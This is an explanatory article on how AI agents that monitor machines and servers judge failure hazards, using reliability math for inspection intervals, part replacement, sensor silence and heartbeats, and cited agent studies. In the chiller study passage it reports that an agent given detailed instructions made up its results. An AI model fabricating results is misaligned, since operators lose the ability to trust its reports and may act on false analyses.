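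Dimidov and Frank also capped the correct answers at 125 cycles. An engine with 300 cycles left counts as having 125, and so does the same engine 100 cycles later. The correct answer falls with use only in the last 125 cycles. In one reply, a model noted that the sensor readings were flat and gave the maximum of 125. This was a reasonable way to use the readings, but the model didn't have to decide whether the engine's age mattered.

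Every engine in this data set eventually wears out, so a model that always expects decline is never wrong about the direction. A model that always ignores the past would likewise do well on questions about coin flips. High scores on both would be more convincing than a high score on either alone, but a model might still be using the words "coin" and "engine" to choose the rule.

### Maintenance records from real plants

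Real maintenance records can be harder to use than simulated sensor readings. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) built an agent to analyse several years of records from 11 chillers (large cooling machines). In one experiment, they removed the agent's ready-made analysis functions, so it had to write code instead. Running on Mistral Large, an older model, the agent could still find and summarise past jobs, but it couldn't predict future ones.

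Telling the agent to use a Markov model, which predicts the next state from the current one, didn't help. When Zhou and Patel gave more detailed instructions, the agent made up its results. They tried only one prediction task, so the result is weak evidence of how often such an agent would fail.

A Markov model might not have suited these machines anyway. In 2017, one chiller's repairs were concentrated in the summer, while its routine maintenance was spread fairly evenly over the year. A simple Markov model that predicts the next job from the type of the last one ignores both the season and the time since the last repair. For a chiller like this, a winter without repairs is little reason to expect few repairs in July.

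*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes agents developed to help analysts at process plants, where fewer than 20% of alarms from existing monitoring systems are considered informative. The agents search past records for similar cases and use them to recommend maintenance. Löwenmark and colleagues acknowledge that the agents lack a robust view of how a fault will develop, so their advice about when to make repairs is based mainly on how serious the fault is now. This could be misleading when two faults look equally serious but one is stable and the other is getting worse.

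## How a wrong view of the hazard affects checking, maintenance and alarms

No study seems to have measured the losses that result when a monitoring agent has a wrong view of the hazard. Simple reliability engineering models can still show which mistakes would be expensive. The costs below are calculated from such models, mostly with invented prices, and were not observed in agents.

### How often to check

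Suppose an agent looks after a server whose faults go unnoticed until the agent checks. Each check costs c, faults begin at a constant rate of k a day, and an unnoticed fault does d of damage a day. An agent that checks every T days spends c/T a day on checks. A fault may begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts half the interval before the agent finds it, as *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* explains. The total cost per day is therefore

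C(T) = c/T + kdT/2

Setting the derivative, −c/T² + kd/2, to zero gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c / (kd))

If a check costs $0.05, faults occur at a rate of 1% a day and each undetected fault does $1,000 of damage a day, the interval between checks that minimizes total cost is 0.1 days, or 2.4 hours. The agent then spends 50 cents a day on checks and loses an average of 50 cents a day to faults.

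Five cents is a realistic price. In the monitoring experiments by Maldaner and colleagues, GPT-5.4's median run with the sleep tool cost $1.17 and the median number of tool calls was 19.5, which is about six cents a call. Those agents paused for ten seconds at most. On this server, a check every ten seconds would cost $432 a day. (The benchmark's events came within ten minutes, so its hazard was far higher. Five minutes into a task, ten-second pauses would be right if each minute of delay cost about $27.)

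The square-root rule is a good approximation. Baker (1990), in *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?*, solved a similar problem exactly for a machine that earns $1,000 a day, fails at a rate of 1% a day, and costs $100 to inspect and $5,000 to repair. The best interval is 4.66 days, and the rule gives 4.47. Using the rule would reduce the daily profit of $906 by about four cents. Inspecting every day would cut the profit to $845, and inspecting every ten days only to $894.

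Costs change slowly near the best interval. An interval r times too long or too short multiplies the cost by (r + 1/r)/2. Because the best interval depends on the square root of the fault rate, an agent that gets the fault rate wrong by a factor of four gets the interval wrong by a factor of two, which adds 25% to the cost. A tenfold error in the fault rate adds 74%.

The gambler's fallacy therefore costs little here. Suppose the server has machine A's known, constant hazard of 1% a day, and after a quiet month the agent concludes that the hazard has risen to 4%. The agent will check every 1.2 hours, and the total cost will be $1.25 a day instead of $1. Ignoring cumulative risk is far more expensive. If the agent decides that 1% a day is negligible and skips all checks for 30 days, the expected damage is about $4,080, compared with a total cost of $30 for checking as usual.

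### Intervals that change with age

When the hazard changes with age, its current value h(t) takes the place of k. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, express this as the number of checks per day at age t:

n(t) = √(h(t)d / (2c))

The method comes from *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, which also gives a schedule that limits the worst-case cost when nobody knows the probability of failure. The table shows the formula's results for the three machines from the first section, using the server's prices for all three and assuming no fault so far.

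| Age | Machine A: constant, known | Machine B: rising, shape 2 | Machine C: constant, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2.4 hours | 5.4 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 50 days | 2.4 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 100 days | 2.4 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.4 hours |

Machine B needs more frequent checks as it ages. In an example by Kaio and Osaki with a different rising hazard, the first four intervals between checks in the best schedule are 123, 77, 70 and 67 units of time. Their formula gives a slightly different schedule, which costs less than 0.5% more than the best one.

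If an agent treated machine B's hazard as a constant 1% and checked every 2.4 hours until it failed, its costs would be about 9% higher than those of an agent that shortened its intervals correctly. If an agent learned nothing from machine C's 100 quiet days and still checked every 2.4 hours, its costs by then would be about 6% too high. So for checking, getting the average rate roughly right matters more than getting right how the hazard changes over time. Engineers have found much the same with ageing structures. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that, in earlier studies of single components, inspecting at regular intervals or whenever the failure probability reached a fixed threshold cost about as much as an optimal plan.

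If each check can also miss an existing fault, with probability b, the best interval between checks is multiplied by √((1 − b)/(1 + b)). For an agent that misses one fault in five, an interval of 2.4 hours becomes about two hours. This assumes that each check is an independent chance to notice the fault, which may be too optimistic for an agent that misreads the same page in the same way every time.

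### When to replace a part

Planned replacement helps only if a new part is safer than the old one. If the hazard is constant, a new part is no safer, because a working part of any age has the same expected remaining life as a new one. If the hazard falls with age, replacement makes failure more likely, because it swaps a part that has already run without failing for one that may have a defect.

Koutas and Straub (2026), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, give the long-run cost of replacing a part at age T, or when it fails if that comes sooner. It is the expected cost per part divided by the expected time in service. If a planned replacement costs p and a failure costs f, the cost per day is

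g(T) = [p·S(T) + f·(1 − S(T))] / ∫₀ᵀ S(u) du

At a constant hazard λ, the integral equals (1 − S(T))/λ, so the formula becomes

g(T) = λ[f + p·S(T)/(1 − S(T))]

The term with p shrinks as T grows, so the cheapest policy is never to replace a working part.

Replacing a part before it fails can save money if the part wears out. In one example, the part's life follows a Weibull distribution with a shape of 2 and a characteristic life of 100 days, a planned replacement costs 1, and a failure costs 5. The best replacement age is then about 51 days. Replacing parts at that age costs 4.1 per 100 days, although 23% of them fail before they reach it. An agent that assumed a constant hazard would run every part until it failed. The mean life is 88.6 days, so this would cost 5.6 per 100 days, about 38% more.

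Now suppose that the part has the same mean life but a constant hazard, and the agent wrongly believes that it wears out. By replacing the part at 51 days, the agent pays 7.1 per 100 days instead of 5.6, about 26% more. Failures are just as frequent, and the agent also pays to replace working parts.

Which mistake costs more depends on how bad a failure is.

| Cost of a failure (planned replacement = 1) | Best age if the part wears out | Extra cost of missing real wear | Extra cost of imagining wear |
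|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 109 days | 3% | 21% |
| 5 | 51 days | 38% | 26% |
| 20 | 23 days | 158% | 17% |

When nobody knows whether a part wears out, it is safer to assume that it does if a failure would have very serious consequences. If the consequences would be minor, this assumption mostly leads to wasted parts.

An agent can also estimate the hazard correctly and then apply a bad rule. For example, it might replace a part only once tomorrow's expected failure cost exceeds the price of a replacement. If a failure costs five times as much as a replacement, the agent would wait until tomorrow's risk is above 20%. Koutas and Straub describe this threshold as a default choice that can perform poorly. Here it would be useless, because the risk doesn't reach 20% until a part is about 1,115 days old, and practically every part fails long before then.

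The rule is wrong because it treats the price of a replacement as money the agent could save by waiting. The agent will have to replace the part eventually, so waiting a day saves only one day's share of the long-run cost, or about 0.041. Waiting also risks a failure, which costs 4 more than a planned replacement. Waiting therefore stops being worthwhile when the daily risk of failure passes 0.041/4, or about 1%, which happens at 51 days.

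### What a long silence means

A long period without failure reports is reassuring for machine C and for any part whose hazard falls with age. It is worrying for machine B, and neither reassuring nor worrying for machine A. This assumes that the agent would have heard about a failure, but a dead sensor would not report one.

Bayes' rule shows how much a silence should raise suspicion of the sensor. Let q be the chance that the sensor died just after its last message, and suppose that a working sensor sends messages at random at a rate of r a day. A dead sensor is certain to be silent, while a working one stays silent for t days with probability exp(−rt). The chance that the sensor is dead is then

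P(dead | silent for t days) = q / (q + (1 − q)·exp(−rt))

The table starts from a 1% chance.

| Days of silence | Sensor that reports every 2 days on average | Sensor that reports every 100 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 1.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 2.7% |

An agent should inspect a sensor that usually reports every other day if it has sent nothing for ten days. But if a sensor reports only rare failures, ten days without a report is almost no evidence of whether it works.

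Suppose the second sensor is used only to report failures of machine A. After 100 days without a report, there is a 1.7% chance that the machine has already failed unnoticed, which is higher than the 1% risk that a working machine A will fail tomorrow. An agent that considers only tomorrow's hazard would miss the larger risk.

A regular signal, or heartbeat, makes silence much more informative. Suppose a sensor sends one every hour, the network loses one in 1,000 at random, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that the sensor has failed in the past hour. After one missing heartbeat, the chance that the sensor has failed is 9%, and after a second in a row it is 99%. If a network fault can block several heartbeats at once, the second missing heartbeat is weaker evidence of failure.

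Real systems fail in this way. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes software for running agents in which the watchdog, a program that monitors other programs, stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. The fix included a heartbeat file whose age an independent job can check. In another incident, the system's gateway was down for nine hours while three separate alarms failed to alert anyone. A quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the emergency one, another program only logged a warning, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked.

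Backups that can fail unnoticed need testing for the same reason. Without tests, a backup can be broken for months before anyone needs it. Willeke considers two redundant components that each fail every 480 hours on average. If someone tests both every day and repairs any failure at once, both will fail on the same day only about once in 9,600 hours.

Agents also have to check that something didn't happen before they report that it didn't. *GroundEval* (2026) includes a test of this, with questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. To pass, the agent must correctly answer "no" and must also have looked in the places where the report should be. The test measures how thoroughly an agent searches records, but not what it infers from a long silence.

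### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to put the failure model and the age of each part in the agent's instructions. The instructions might specify that a bearing went into service on 3 March, that its lifetime follows a Weibull distribution with a shape of 2 and a characteristic life of 100 days, and that its age resets to zero only when someone replaces it. Nobody seems to have tested such instructions on agents, so their value is only an inference.

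The closest evidence is about elapsed time. Telling agents outright that an event had passed stopped them from treating it as upcoming, but stating only how much time had passed did little to improve their decisions about whether to repeat a lookup. Cheng and colleagues also found that a general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules, with examples of when to check again, helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini substantially but made little difference to most others. Instructions about a hazard should therefore probably name the distribution and also say what to do at each age.

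Willeke estimates a failure model by fitting a Weibull curve to failures among 200 components. The failures began after about 200 weeks and then accelerated. The shape parameter is 6.1, which clearly indicates wear, and by the end of the records the expected remaining life has fallen to a third of its original value. If only a few failures are available for the fit, the instructions should describe the shape as uncertain.

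An agent should get a part's age from a permanent record. *Springdrift* (2026) describes software that adds the time, the system's uptime and any overdue jobs to an agent's prompt at every cycle, without the model having to request them. An earlier version measured the agent's recent performance with counters that reset at each restart, which made the figures noisy, so its designers switched to a saved history. If a part's age were kept in a counter that reset the same way, a worn bearing would look new after every restart. This example describes a design and does not test whether it helps agents judge hazards better.

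The evidence for having software do the calculations is more direct. Agents did much better on maintenance tasks with specialised calculation tools than without them. Li and colleagues also found that success fell by 21.3 percentage points when agents had to find and load the right data themselves, which is a reason to supply the data. But these tests scored forecasts and other maintenance work, not whether agents used a stated hazard correctly.

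Letting the agent write its own forecasting software is riskier. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) gave agents two hours to build a predictor from the records of some machines, then tested it on machines the agent had never seen. Over 24 data sets, the strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, removed an average of 43% of a simple baseline's error, counting any result worse than the baseline as zero. Standard automated modelling software scored less than half as much. But nearly one in ten of Astra's runs produced a predictor worse than the baseline, and repeated runs by the same agent could differ by more than 30 points on a single data set. An operator should therefore test such a predictor on other machines before relying on it. If the agent already has the shape, the characteristic life and the age, it can calculate the hazard with one line of ordinary code,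 without building a predictor.

Chen and colleagues also found that Astra's advantage came mostly from studying each machine's data. Astra's plans were worth 6 to 13 points more than a weaker agent's when the agents could examine the data, but only about a point and a half more when they planned from a description alone. To plan well, an agent probably needs a particular bearing's records as well as the general knowledge that bearings wear out.

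Operators can also ask the agent separately for the risk in the next interval and the risk over the whole period. Comparing the two answers can expose a wrong method. For machine B at day 100, the correct answers are 2% for the next day and 50% for the next 30 days. An agent that answers 2% and 45% is treating the hazard as constant from now on, and one that answers 2% and 60% is adding up the daily risks. People judge long-term risks better when they see multi-year odds, but nobody seems to have tested this safeguard on agents.

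The right period over which to estimate the risk of failure depends on the decision. Whether to replace a part now depends on the risk before the next check, and whether to order a spare depends on the risk before the spare would arrive.

Tests on agents partly support setting the checking schedule outside the model. Maldaner and colleagues tested a waiting tool that took over the timing of checks, and it greatly reduced GPT-5.4's costs while raising its success rate. The tool's schedule was not based on a hazard, however, so the advantage of the square-root rule is an inference from the calculations above. The agent could still ask for more frequent checks after finding a fault. Because skipping checks does much more harm than making too many, the software should not let the agent reduce them below a fixed minimum only because no faults have appeared for a while.
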